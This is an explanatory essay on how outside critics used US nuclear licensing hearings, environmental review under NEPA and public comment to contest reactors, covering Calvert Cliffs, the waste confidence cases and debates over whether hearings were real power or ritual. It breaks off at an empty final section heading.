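# Licensing hearings, environmental review and public comment as openings for outside critics

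## How hazardous projects are approved, and where outsiders can enter

In the United States, a company needs a federal agency's permission to build something as hazardous as a nuclear reactor. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, Congress gave people outside the industry several formal ways to influence that decision: a hearing on the project itself, a chance to comment on the standards it would have to meet, and a published study of its environmental effects. Neighbours, environmental groups, dissenting scientists and state governments used them. Some of the hardest fights were over reactors, which are also the easiest example of how the hearing, comments and study fit together.

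### Licences, rules and courts

An agency is a government body that Congress creates by statute, with a defined job and the power to make binding decisions within it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated civilian nuclear power until the mid-1970s, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done so since.

Agencies make most of their binding decisions by issuing licences or rules. A licence allows one named applicant to do a specific thing, such as build a reactor of a given design on a given site. A rule sets a standard for everybody in a class, such as the amount of radiation that any plant may release. A disputed licence case is something like a trial, with parties, evidence and judges. Rulemaking is more like legislation, in that the agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and then issues a final text.

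Once the NRC has settled a question by rule, it is mostly closed when an individual licence comes up. With its generic environmental study for new reactors, for example, the agency settles by rule the effects that most reactors share and leaves site-specific effects to each licence. It expects this to save $37.7 million over ten years, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade body for publicly owned utilities. A critic worried about one of the shared effects has to take part in the rulemaking, possibly years before anyone proposes a reactor nearby.

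The last place to challenge a project is in court. Under the U.S. Code, a challenge to a final NRC order goes straight to a federal court of appeals. The judges work from the record, meaning the documents and evidence the agency had before it, and do not redo the engineering. They ask whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the required procedure and gave reasons that the evidence supports. If it did not, they usually send the decision back, and the agency may then reach the same result with better reasons. So a critic who wants to win in court has to get the evidence into the record long before the lawsuit, and even a win seldom ends a project outright.

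### Three statutes

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 covers nearly all federal agencies. Under its rulemaking procedure, called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and explains its final decision. In April 2026, for example, the NRC proposed to let applicants for commercial reactors rely on test data from government demonstration reactors. It received 136 separate comments and issued the final rule in October. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the comments led the NRC to clarify that applicants must still meet every existing requirement and to give examples of the information they could use. The change was small, but the agency had to read the objections and reply to them.

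Congress exempted several kinds of agency action from notice and comment, including general statements of policy and rules of agency procedure. This leaves a large gap for anyone who cares about hearings, because hearing rules are procedural. The NRC (2025) relied on the exemption when it rescinded several of its hearing regulations without asking for comment, on the ground that the changes did not affect outsiders' substantive rights.

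Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 establishes the right to a hearing on a reactor. If "any person whose interest may be affected" asks for a hearing, the Commission must hold one and admit that person as a party. An outsider admitted this way is called an intervenor and can file evidence and appeal. A contention is a specific objection that an intervenor asks the licensing board to decide, and a hearing held because someone has raised an acceptable contention is called a contested hearing. In 1957 Congress added a mandatory hearing, which the Commission must hold on every reactor construction permit even when nobody objects.

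The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1970, applies to much more than nuclear power. Before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement (EIS), a detailed study of the effects and the alternatives. NEPA covers a privately owned reactor because the permit is a federal action, but it does not cover a private project that needs no federal permit, money or land.

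Before NEPA, the AEC considered only radiation and national security, and left other harms to other authorities. *Federal and State Responsibilities in the Environmental Control of Nuclear Power Plants*, a prize-winning student note from New York University's law school, recounts how warm water from the Indian Point plant on the Hudson attracted thousands of spawning bass in 1963. Two million fish died before the owner screened the water intake. After 1970, NEPA required the AEC to consider such losses in its own decisions, and in 1971 a federal appeals court held in *Calvert Cliffs* that the agency had to weigh them itself.

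### A regulator that was also a promoter

These openings would have mattered less if critics had trusted the AEC, but Congress had told the agency both to encourage nuclear power and to keep it safe. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) traces the mandatory hearing to this dual role. In 1957, members of Congress thought licensing was too opaque, largely because the agency that judged reactors also encouraged them. When the utility and its regulator both want the plant, an intervenor may be the only participant with a reason to look hard for its flaws.

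Davis (1972), a lawyer and engineer who worked in the power industry, explained the AEC's answer to this criticism in the survey *Taming the Technological Tyger*. Only the five commissioners were responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, while the development and regulatory staffs below them reported separately and worked in different places. This did not satisfy the critics, because the commissioners made the final decisions on licences. A Vermont conservation group challenged the double role in court in January 1972. Congress ended it with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Act abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. The promotional work went to a separate agency and is now with the Department of Energy.

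The NRC now argues that the original reason for the mandatory hearing went away with the AEC. That is correct as a matter of statute, but pressure to build can also come from outside an agency. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and Executive Order 14300 of 2025 both press the NRC to license faster, and the order is part of an effort to expand nuclear capacity. In an October 2026 announcement, the NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, described the agency as "enabling the safe and secure deployment and expansion of nuclear technologies" (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026).

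### One reactor, from application to operation

Suppose that in 1972 a utility wants to build a reactor on a river, and a fishing club downstream objects. Davis sets out the steps the utility would have to take.

1. The utility files its application. The main part is a Preliminary Safety Analysis Report, which describes the design, the site and the accidents that the engineers have planned for. The utility files an environmental report too. The AEC sends copies of the application to state and local officials, so the club can start asking questions at the town hall. Often the utility and the AEC's staff have already talked informally about the site, and the club had no part in that.

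2. The staff review the application, generally for a year or more, and put hundreds of written technical questions to the utility. Alongside them works the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts from outside the AEC. It questions the utility as well and then writes the Commission a public letter listing its concerns. The club can read that letter, the staff's own safety analysis and the EIS. For a group without engineers these are probably the most useful documents in the whole process, because people with expertise and access have already marked the weak points.

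3. The AEC announces a public hearing before a licensing board of two technical experts and a lawyer. A member of the club may make a "limited appearance", which means stating a view and sitting down again. Or the club may intervene as a party, and then the board has to decide the matters in dispute. If nobody intervenes, the board still checks that the application contains enough information and that the staff's review was adequate. Since *Calvert Cliffs* it must also judge for itself the balance that the staff struck between environmental harm and the plant's benefits.

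4. The board rules. If it grants the permit, the club can ask the Commission (in some cases an appeal board) to review the decision, and after that it can go to court.

5. The utility builds the plant and applies for a second licence, to operate it. The steps are much the same, except that the AEC need not hold a hearing unless someone asks for one or the Commission sees a substantial public interest. The club may intervene and sue again. By now, however, the plant is standing and the utility has spent the money, so a refusal would cost far more than it would have at the start.

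Projects always needed permits from other bodies besides the AEC. A Duke Power executive told Congress that a single project in South Carolina, which included the Oconee reactors, had required dealings with 61 government bodies. Each was in principle another place where the club could intervene and where the utility's plans could go wrong.

A utility that applied in December 2026 would follow the same basic steps, but their timing would differ. Before breaking ground, it could apply for a combined licence to build and operate the plant. That would limit the club's second chance at a hearing. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC must give notice at least 180 days before the operator is due to load fuel, and an affected person has 60 days to request a hearing. The request must show, on its face, that the plant does not or will not meet the criteria in its licence, and what that would mean for safety.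 Even after granting a hearing, the NRC must let the plant run in the meantime if it finds reasonable assurance that the public is safe.

The mandatory hearing has changed more. For years the NRC used it as a final check on whether the staff's review was sufficient, and more recently conducted it entirely on paper, between the staff and the applicant. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) names the Kemmerer Unit 1 power reactor and the Hermes 2 test reactor as recent cases under the version adopted in 2024. Since June 2026 the hearing has been a public meeting, run by a staff facilitator and held about 30 days after the NRC formally accepts an application. Members of the public have up to three hours in total to speak, in turns of five minutes each, and two more weeks to submit written comments.

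The NRC calls this an expansion of public participation. Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a Pennsylvania watchdog group, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* that the new hearing comes before any safety review exists and produces no findings. Both descriptions seem accurate, because the new hearing lets the public speak, which the old one did not, but no longer requires anyone to make a decision.

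Outsiders can still obtain contested hearings, but these now run on a schedule. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, by the investment writer Gayed (2026), summarises a rule that took effect on 3 December 2026. Our fishing club would still have 60 days to request a hearing on a reactor of new design. If the board admits a contention, the evidentiary hearing normally begins at once, whereas boards used to wait for the staff to finish their technical review. The target is to complete the whole proceeding within 262 days of the hearing notice. The NRC did take comments on this rule, and afterwards dropped a plan to make petitioners submit more of their case up front. It expects about 15 proceedings a year to draw hearing requests. Of these, it expects boards to grant requests in roughly 60% and about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing. The test for admitting a contention is no stricter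 than before, but the club may have to argue its case before the staff finish their analysis.

The NRC is also narrowing the advisory committee's role. In November 2026 it announced a rule to focus the committee on novel and safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Outsiders will presumably have less independent criticism to read about reactors of familiar design.

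### Four kinds of leverage

Leverage here means an outsider's ability to get information, force an answer, delay a decision or change it. A procedure can provide only one of these, and much of the disagreement about public participation comes from people having different kinds of leverage in mind.

Information is the easiest thing for an agency to give. The fishing club can use a safety analysis or an environmental impact statement at the hearing, or take it to a newspaper, a state legislator or the utility's lenders, so the information is useful even when the club has no chance of winning at the hearing.

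Officials who have a duty to answer an objection can reject it but cannot ignore it. A licensing board must rule on a contention it has admitted, and an agency making a rule must respond to significant comments. The duty is much weaker at the new mandatory hearing, where the staff should answer questions as far as practicable and "consider" comments in their review as appropriate.

Delay can end a project that no official ever rejected, because a utility that cannot start building, or cannot switch on what it has built, still has to pay interest and staff. Davis mentions a reactor that would have discharged heated water into Cayuga Lake, in New York State. An organised group fought it, and the project was postponed indefinitely. The drawback is that a bad objection can delay a plant for as long as a good one.

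Refusing permission is the strongest form of refusal, but outsiders can't do it themselves and have to persuade someone who can. In California, a utility had won a permit for a reactor near an active earthquake fault, and opponents failed to reopen the case because they filed too late. *Federal and State Responsibilities in the Environmental Control of Nuclear Power Plants* records that the AEC later concluded that the site was unsatisfactory and the utility withdrew. The reactor was never built, but it is unclear how much credit the critics deserve.

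People who have studied or taken part in these proceedings disagree about what they achieved. Some think the proceedings gave critics real power, because regulators and companies had to disclose what they knew, defend it, and sometimes change their plans. Others think hearings and comment periods were a ritual in which officials who had already decided let the public talk. A third view is that the proceedings produced long and costly disputes with little bearing on safety. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) presents this view from the side of the industry's lawyers.

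## The case that these openings gave critics real power

Lawyers made this case most forcefully, including some who had sued agencies and won. They argued that one outsider with a good lawyer may have more influence than thousands of letters, because officials in a hearing have to answer questions. An agency can call a reactor safe in a press release without defending the claim, but in a hearing an opponent can ask for the document behind it, question the engineer who wrote that document, and get both the document and the answers into the record. If the record shows that the agency skipped a step required by statute, a court can send the decision back.

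The historian Paul Sabin has studied these lawyers. According to the legal scholarship site Jotwell's review of his work, the lawyers rejected both the New Deal's trust in government experts and the conservative preference for free markets. They wanted active citizens, with professionals of their own, to hold agencies to the public interest. But Sabin thinks that relying on experts limited the alliances the lawyers could make, and that their attacks on agencies weakened support for government itself, perhaps more than they intended.

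### Sax and the Hudson expressway

Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Defending the Environment* (1971). A *Book Review* in the Natural Resources Journal called him the nation's foremost expert on environmental law, though it found the book less closely reasoned than his earlier work on water. Sax thought Americans had let administrative agencies take over the citizen's job of defending the public interest. He wanted any citizen to be able to sue to protect a shared resource, before a judge independent of the agency.

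Sax's essay *Rocky's Road*, drawn from the book, describes a six-lane expressway that New York State planned in the 1960s. It would have run 10.4 miles along the Hudson, partly on landfill in shallows rich in marine life. To protect the river, federal agencies had to refer any plan affecting it to the Secretary of the Interior, and a state commission could halt projects temporarily and hold hearings. The commission's chairman was a cousin of Governor Nelson Rockefeller, who wanted the road. Before the hearing, the chairman wrote to the governor that the commission would probably approve it by about 8 March, and that hearings "will not affect the construction schedule at all". Only two of the 43 people who spoke favoured the road, but the commission approved it. The Secretary of the Interior, who had opposed the road in 1965, told his staff in May 1968 that he would not stand in its way, apparently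 before his department had finished studying it.

Much of this came out because a House subcommittee questioned the officials. Meanwhile, a citizens' committee, the Sierra Club and the village of Tarrytown had sued. In 1969 a federal judge stopped the project under a nineteenth-century law that required the consent of Congress to build a dike in navigable water, and the state never built the expressway.

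Sax's example is better evidence for the power of lawsuits than of hearings. The public hearing achieved nothing. The opponents won because a judge had a clear rule to enforce, unrelated to fish or traffic.

### How the AEC ended up in court

Supporters of this view usually cite *Calvert Cliffs*, where the hearing also went badly for the critics at first. In the late 1960s Baltimore Gas and Electric planned two reactors on Chesapeake Bay, about 45 miles from Washington. The Atomic Energy Commission announced the construction permits in 1969, after a two-day hearing. The plant would cost an estimated $387.1 million, and the company hoped to finish one reactor in 1973 and the other in 1974.

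Seven scientists from Johns Hopkins University led the opposition. They worried about warm water and about tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that they thought would build up in seafood. The licensing board was not convinced about the tritium, and the AEC refused to consider the warm water because it was not a radiation hazard. One of the scientists called the hearing "pure window-dressing", according to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history sponsored by the NRC.

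When NEPA took effect in January 1970, the AEC had to write rules for applying it. In February one of its lawyers told the commissioners that a court would probably read the Act as widening their duties, and later that year the general counsel warned that the draft rules probably did not go far enough. The commissioners strengthened them somewhat, but they feared delay. The average construction permit review had already grown from about ten months in 1967 to about eighteen in 1970.

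The opponents wanted to sue over the warm water and hired Anthony Roisman, a 32-year-old lawyer who had helped found a public-interest firm the year before. Roisman told them that a major lawsuit could be extremely costly and suggested that they begin by petitioning the AEC to apply NEPA to plants already under construction. The AEC turned the petition down for the time being because it had not finished its rules. That gave Roisman a decision he could challenge in court, and he did so in November 1970. In December, days after the final rules appeared, his clients challenged those as well, and the court combined the two cases.

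### The four faults

In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the petitioners accepted the basic sequence in the AEC's new rules, in which the utility reported on environmental effects and the AEC's staff then wrote the impact statement. Judge J. Skelly Wright and two colleagues on the D.C. Circuit found four faults in the rest of the rules.

Under one AEC rule, a hearing board considered environmental effects only if a party or the staff raised them. If nobody did, the staff's environmental statement went along with the file, but the board did not consider it. The AEC thought this satisfied NEPA, which requires the statement to "accompany" a proposal through an agency's review. Wright replied that Congress had wanted officials to do more than pass unopened folders to one another. Boards already checked the staff's work on safety in uncontested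 cases, and he saw no reason to treat the environment differently.

The AEC had also barred environmental issues other than radiation from any hearing announced before 4 March 1971, fourteen months after NEPA took effect. The commission said it needed an orderly transition and that the country was short of power. Wright called the delay "shocking". He wrote that an urgent need for electricity might justify a strict time limit in a particular case, but not a ban in every case.

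The third fault was that the AEC relied on other agencies' standards. If a state certified that a plant met its limits on water pollution, for example, the AEC would not consider that pollution further. But certification means only that the damage is below a permitted limit. NEPA requires somebody to ask whether the remaining damage is worth the electricity, and nobody would have done so under the AEC's rules, because the certifying agency does not consider the electricity.

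Finally, for plants that had received construction permits before NEPA, including Calvert Cliffs, the AEC would collect environmental reports but would not order changes until the owner applied for an operating licence. Wright pointed out that the plant would be complete by then and changes might be too expensive, so the later hearing could become "a hollow exercise". He told the AEC to seriously consider temporarily halting construction.

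In the best-known passage, on the hearing boards, Wright called it unrealistic to expect that an intervenor with enough information, energy and money would always challenge the staff. The AEC therefore had to examine environmental effects itself at every important stage, and could not "sit back, like an umpire" and decide only the disputes that outsiders brought to it. A footnote in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* traces the umpire comparison to *Scenic Hudson*, a 1965 case in which another appeals court had told the Federal Power Commission much the same thing.

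This passage is slightly awkward for the view that intervenors had power, because Wright assumed they would often be absent. He therefore made the agency do some of the critics' work, and the boards kept that duty until the NRC removed it in 2026.

Wright was also careful about what a court could do. Judges would enforce NEPA's procedures strictly, but they could probably reverse the final balance only if it was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight. (The Supreme Court has since made even the procedural review more deferential, most recently in *Seven County* in 2025.)

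His reasoning was weakest on water quality. *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, welcomed the ruling's broad effect but called the AEC's reading of the statute reasonable too. The senators behind NEPA and the water law had both indicated in debate that a state certificate would settle the water quality question. Congress largely restored that position in the Clean Water Act of 1972, so the critics' victory on this point lasted about fifteen months.

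### What stopped, and for how long

In August 1971 the AEC announced that it would not appeal the court's ruling. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, wanted better relations with environmentalists. The AEC published new rules on 3 September. According to Walker, applicants now had to compare a plant's environmental costs with its benefits and discuss the consequences of most kinds of accident, though not the very worst. The AEC's staff had to assess every environmental effect independently. Owners of plants under construction had to show why work should not stop until the new review was complete. According to a 1973 AEC draft, reprinted in Will Davis's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8* (2019), environmental groups generally thought the new rules fully met the court's demands.

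Counts of the affected plants differ a little. The AEC's director of regulation first told the commissioners that there were 60 cases involving 83 reactors. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* (Will Davis, 2018) quotes the agency's published figure for 1971, which was 66 applications covering 97 reactors. Another five reactors had received operating licences since NEPA took effect, and ten had older provisional licences. The magazine *Resources* reported at the time that about a third of the 97 were already under construction.

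It is harder to say how long the case stopped licensing. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* (Will Davis, 2019) attributes a 17-month halt, ending in May 1972, to *Calvert Cliffs*. But that halt would have begun around December 1970, and the court ruled in late July 1971. Davis also quotes an AEC passage saying that, at the start of 1972, the agency had issued no construction permit or full-power operating licence for about a year. The AEC called the ruling "a principal factor", but that gap also began before the ruling. The ruling can therefore explain at most about ten months of the 17-month halt. The earlier months must have had some other cause, possibly the backlog of applications that the AEC was already complaining about.

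The halt applied to new permits and licences, and most construction continued. Resources found only partial suspensions in a few cases, largely over transmission lines. For later plants, the environmental study added a step before construction. Engineering firms and the AEC first expected this to add two years to a project, but by 1973 the AEC was finishing its environmental statements for construction permits in under ten months on average.

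Walker thinks the AEC brought much of this on itself. The Army Corps of Engineers, which also builds things, accepted its duties under NEPA much more readily. He argues that the delays would probably have been shorter and less chaotic if the AEC had done the same in 1970. Nobody can test this claim, but the warnings from the AEC's own lawyers make it fairly convincing.

The Calvert Cliffs plant was still built. In November 1971 the AEC let construction continue during the new review, on the grounds that further work would do little environmental harm and stopping would be very expensive. Wright had worried that money already spent would have this effect. The first reactor entered service in 1975 and the second in 1977. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had cleared the second to load fuel in 1976, during another pause in full-power licensing that followed court decisions. There is little basis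 for saying that the lawsuit saved the bay, since two expert studies in Maryland had already concluded that the plant was unlikely to do it serious harm.

There is better evidence that critics changed what utilities built. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of nuclear regulation, utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers or ponds, which keep warm water out of rivers. They gave in when lawsuits, postponements and bad publicity began to look more expensive than the towers. By 1971 most nuclear plants under construction or planned on inland waterways included cooling systems. Most of this happened before Wright's ruling, and the press and Congress were pushing for the same change, so intervenors deserve only part of the credit.

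### Core cooling, nuclear waste and the Byron reactor

The emergency core cooling hearings of 1972–73 are the usual example of what questioning can reveal. In small-scale tests in Idaho, about 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, but news of them got out. Critics attacked the interim safety standards that the AEC had issued in response to the tests, and the agency agreed to hold a public hearing on the standards. The hearing took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that the testimony showed divisions among the AEC's experts, and that the final rule made "small but important revisions" to the standards.

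In the waste cases, outsiders used the courts to make an agency return to a question it would have preferred to avoid. Reactors produce spent fuel, and the United States has no permanent place to put it. In the late 1970s, the state of Minnesota and a New England citizens' group challenged the NRC's decision to let two plants store more spent fuel in their pools. In *Minnesota v. NRC* (1979), the appeals court that had decided *Calvert Cliffs* left the permissions in force. But it told the NRC to consider whether a disposal site would be available by the time the plants' licences expired and, if not, whether the fuel could safely stay where it was.

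The NRC responded in 1984 with a general finding, known as waste confidence, that a disposal site would open in time. As the date slipped, it revised the finding, and by 2010 it said only that a site would be available "when necessary". Several states, an Indian community and environmental groups sued. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the court threw out the revised finding because the NRC had not studied what would happen if no site ever opened and had not properly examined leaks and fires in the storage pools.

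That August the NRC suspended all final licence decisions that depended on the finding. It lifted the suspension about two years later, after completing a new environmental study and a new rule, which the court upheld in 2016. Existing reactors kept running throughout, and there is still no disposal site. The states and their allies won a long delay and a much more thorough analysis, but the NRC then resumed issuing licences.

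Local intervenors, including the League of Women Voters of Rockford, argued that Commonwealth Edison was not checking its contractors' construction work at the Byron plant in Illinois well enough. In January 1984 the hearing board agreed and refused the nearly finished plant an operating licence. An appeal board sent the case back because it decided that the hearing board should have taken more evidence first. The new hearings examined a large programme in which the utility had reinspected its contractors' work. This time the board was satisfied, and it authorised the licence in October.

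Byron is probably the best example of intervenors' power on safety, because the utility had to defend the quality of its wiring and welds before people who could refuse it a licence. But the refusal lasted only nine months. According to a campaigners' release on Common Dreams (2013), the NRC's commissioners first upheld the denial of a power reactor licence in 2013. That case concerned the foreign ownership of a proposed third unit at Calvert Cliffs.

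### What has to be true for this view to hold

Some of the claims behind this view are fairly easy to check. Critics must be able to join the proceeding while the plans can still change, and they must have enough money and expertise to use it. Courts must be willing to enforce the procedures even when an agency says it is in a hurry. And when a court or a board sends a decision back, the second decision must sometimes differ from the first in substance.

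Two further claims are harder to prove. One is that questioning brings out important facts that would not have emerged through reporters, legislators or leaks. The other is that companies and agencies behave better because they expect a challenge. If a utility adds a cooling tower to avoid a fight, there may be no hearing or lawsuit to count, so a count of the cases critics won could understate their power. It could also miss the harm done when a company drops a good project because the delay would cost too much.

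## The case that hearings and comment periods are a ritual

The scientists who opposed the Calvert Cliffs reactors eventually won in court, but first they lost a hearing that one of them called window-dressing. Some close observers of these proceedings thought that critics normally lost at the hearing and that a successful lawsuit was unusual. In their view, the agency and the company have usually settled the matter before they invite the public to speak. This can happen without corruption, and even a patient, honest board may have very little left to decide. A hearing may even leave the critics worse off than having none, because the agency can then say that it listened to them.

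### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known version of this argument comes from city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on the federal urban renewal, anti-poverty and Model Cities programmes. Model Cities paid for plans to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, and Arnstein had been its chief adviser on citizen participation. She defined participation as power over the result, and called participation without that power an "empty ritual". Her ladder has eight rungs, and residents have more say over the result on each higher rung.

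| Rung | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put residents on advisory committees in order to win their support |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat residents' complaints as a fault in the residents, and try to cure it |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell residents what they plan, often late and with no way to reply |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions but do not promise to use them |
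| 5. Placation | Residents may advise, or hold a few seats, but officials keep the right to decide |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials negotiate and share decisions, under rules neither side can change alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto, on a particular programme |
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme or institution themselves |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation and the next three tokenism. She put public hearings on the fourth rung. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, residents demanded to know why they had been given no part in writing a grant proposal. Officials replied that the meeting itself was an example of participation. They then took a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

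Comments on a proposed federal rule presumably belong on the fourth rung too. Intervenors in a reactor case are harder to place, because their rights go well beyond consultation but the board still decides. That is tokenism by Arnstein's standard, as is nearly every procedure in which a public official has the last word, so the ladder is a poor test of whether a particular hearing was useful. It is also not obvious that a fishing club should have the deciding vote on a power station that serves half a state. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, since neither residents nor officials are a single bloc and a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs.

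In one of her own examples, consultation worked. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents, who couldn't have forced a change, explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their cheques, which the planners hadn't known. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Arnstein also complained that officials measured participation by how many people came to meetings. Her complaint bears on more recent work by Righetti (2026), a law professor at the University of Wyoming, who found the procedures for licensing and siting the Natrium reactor in that state imperfect but full of opportunities for the public to take part. Someone who thinks hearings are a ritual would still want to know what changed because people took those opportunities.

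### Ebbin and Kasper's 48 days

The main study of reactor hearings in this vein is *Citizen Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1974), by the political scientist Steven Ebbin and the physicist Raphael Kasper, both of George Washington University. The National Science Foundation paid for it. They spent 48 days at hearings and interviewed more than 100 people. Duffey, in *Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, a review written for nuclear engineers, pointed out that their advisory committee had mostly environmental connections. (Duffey had connections of his own, as a former technical secretary of the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.)

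Ebbin and Kasper followed the construction permit for the Midland plant in Michigan, the operating licence for Vermont Yankee, and the rulemaking on emergency core cooling. They concluded that the hearing process had failed. The testimony led to some changes in the plants but mostly lengthened the proceedings. The AEC may have wanted hearings to win public support, but they had become a chance for the public to complain. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, said the dialogue sometimes resembled "missing pages of Lewis Carroll". Intervenors had little money, while a utility could pass its costs on to its customers. The citizens and lawyers lacked technical knowledge, and even the scientists who intervened lacked data.

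One complaint here is that the contest was unfair, and the other is that a courtroom-style fight is a bad way to settle an engineering question. More money for intervenors would help make the contest fairer but might do nothing about the second complaint. Ebbin and Kasper thought the hearings were failing, but they wanted to keep them and address both complaints. They recommended that applicants fund intervenors and that utilities announce their plants earlier. They also recommended that the government pay for independent centres to assess environmental effects, and that the AEC hold more hearings on problems common to many plants. They would have kept a hearing before a plant started up, but only to check that the utility had built what it said it would.

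These three proceedings are a small sample, and they were unusually hard fought. Other cases went quickly. According to the court opinion on Justia in a later challenge to the Maine Yankee plant, the hearings for the plant's operating licence took two days on safety and two on the environment, all in 1972, and the parties settled some points by agreement.

### What happened before the hearing

In *Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards* (1968), Arthur Murphy, a Columbia law professor who sat on the AEC's licensing boards, described the review that came before the hearing. The staff generally found gaps in an application or disagreed with parts of it. They sent the company questions, the company amended the application, and the two sides then met informally to resolve what they could. The advisory committee also questioned the company, in closed meetings without a transcript. This private review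 could be demanding, and some applicants compared the committee's meetings to a doctoral examination. The public saw the amended application and the final reports, but not the arguments that had produced them.

By the time of the hearing, the staff and the company had little left to disagree about. They submitted the application as a joint exhibit. In an uncontested case they usually presented nothing more, and the board asked some questions and closed the hearing. As of 1968, no company had persisted with an application that the staff opposed. The AEC had told its boards not to repeat the staff's technical review, after an advisory panel found that some boards were evaluating reactors from scratch. Boards still had to decide for themselves any point that an intervenor disputed.

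Harold Green, a law professor and one of the most persistent critics of the AEC's safety hearings, wrote in *Nuclear Power Licensing and Regulation* (1972) that the AEC and the applicant were typically allied, and that the opposition came from members of the public. The alliance sometimes broke down. At Vermont Yankee, the AEC staff wanted to fill the reactor's containment with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not explode after an accident. The company objected and, surprisingly, so did the intervenors (Cohen, *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, 1979).

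Meanwhile the company was spending money. Many of the plants in Murphy's time would cost more than $100 million, and he expected both sides to be under considerable pressure not to interfere with a reactor once it was built. Labour unions had already argued that so much spending on the Fermi reactor near Detroit would make its operating licence automatic. The AEC had issued the construction permit in August 1956 without a public hearing, although the advisory committee had been "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's safety, in the words of the Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw. The Court rejected the unions' argument in 1961 because the AEC could still refuse the operating licence. The AEC licensed the reactor in 1963, and some of its fuel melted in October 1966.

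After 1962 the only mandatory hearing came before construction. This was sensible, since a later hearing would consider a plant that the company had already paid for, but the design was still unfinished and the board had to accept promises about the rest. For most of this period, companies could also prepare the site before they had a permit. In a 1978 article now on the Cato Institute's website, Marcus Rowden, a former general counsel of the AEC who later chaired the NRC, wrote that the public came in far too late, after utilities had made heavy commitments.

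The uncontested hearing had critics from the start. Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, argued in 1962 that a trial with nobody on the other side was absurd. If the aim was to educate the public, he preferred something like a local press conference with questions. The public meeting that replaced the mandatory hearing in June 2026 is similar to what he proposed. Holding it early partly addresses the complaint about timing, but it is still consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

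### Questions the board would not hear

Many opponents wanted to ask whether a plant was worth the risk or whether anyone needed it, but for a long time they could not. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* describes the fight over a $271 million reactor at Shoreham, on Long Island. People had expected the approval to be routine, and the board refused to consider warm water, as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had refused to at Calvert Cliffs. One AEC rule change called for denying any petition that raised only matters outside the agency's jurisdiction.

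*Calvert Cliffs* opened the hearings to environmental questions in 1971, but the hearings remained mostly closed to the question "how safe is safe enough?" The AEC's rules called for an extremely low probability of a serious release but gave no number. The AEC told designers to plan for the worst "credible" accident without saying what made an accident credible. Murphy thought public relations was part of the reason for this vagueness. He imagined the reaction if the AEC announced that it accepted a one-in-a-billion chance of making part of Queens uninhabitable for a while. Intervenors could not normally challenge the rules in a licence case. In Cohen's sample of cases, boards classed all 18 disputes about accident safety as general questions that did not belong in the hearing.

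Green thought that how much risk to accept for how much benefit was a political question that belonged in the legislature. Critics raised it at hearings only because a closed group in Congress and the AEC controlled atomic energy and gave them no other way to take part. He doubted that the hearings achieved enough to justify their cost and delay, and hoped that the AEC would disclose the risks candidly so that elected politicians could debate them. He nevertheless later represented the citizens who challenged Maine Yankee.

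That case, *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC*, loosened the restriction a little. The court said that meeting all the NRC's rules did not automatically entitle a plant to a licence, and that intervenors could use NEPA to argue that the remaining risk was unacceptable. But it found that nobody had shown the risk at Maine Yankee to be unacceptable. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC*, Chief Judge Bazelon noted that public interest groups might not be able to afford to make that argument.

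Critics also managed to reopen the question of whether a plant was needed, but they gained little from it. At Nine Mile Point in New York State, the Environmental Defense Fund argued that saving energy might make a second reactor unnecessary. The board heard the evidence and then ruled the question out. The AEC overruled the board because the agency would probably have lost in court otherwise. The board reconsidered the question and approved the reactor anyway, on the theory that the utility could close some older plants if demand fell short. Shortly afterwards, the utility postponed the reactor by a year because demand had fallen short. The case is a very good example for the ritual view, although the board's theory was not unreasonable.

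### Why a low refusal rate proves little

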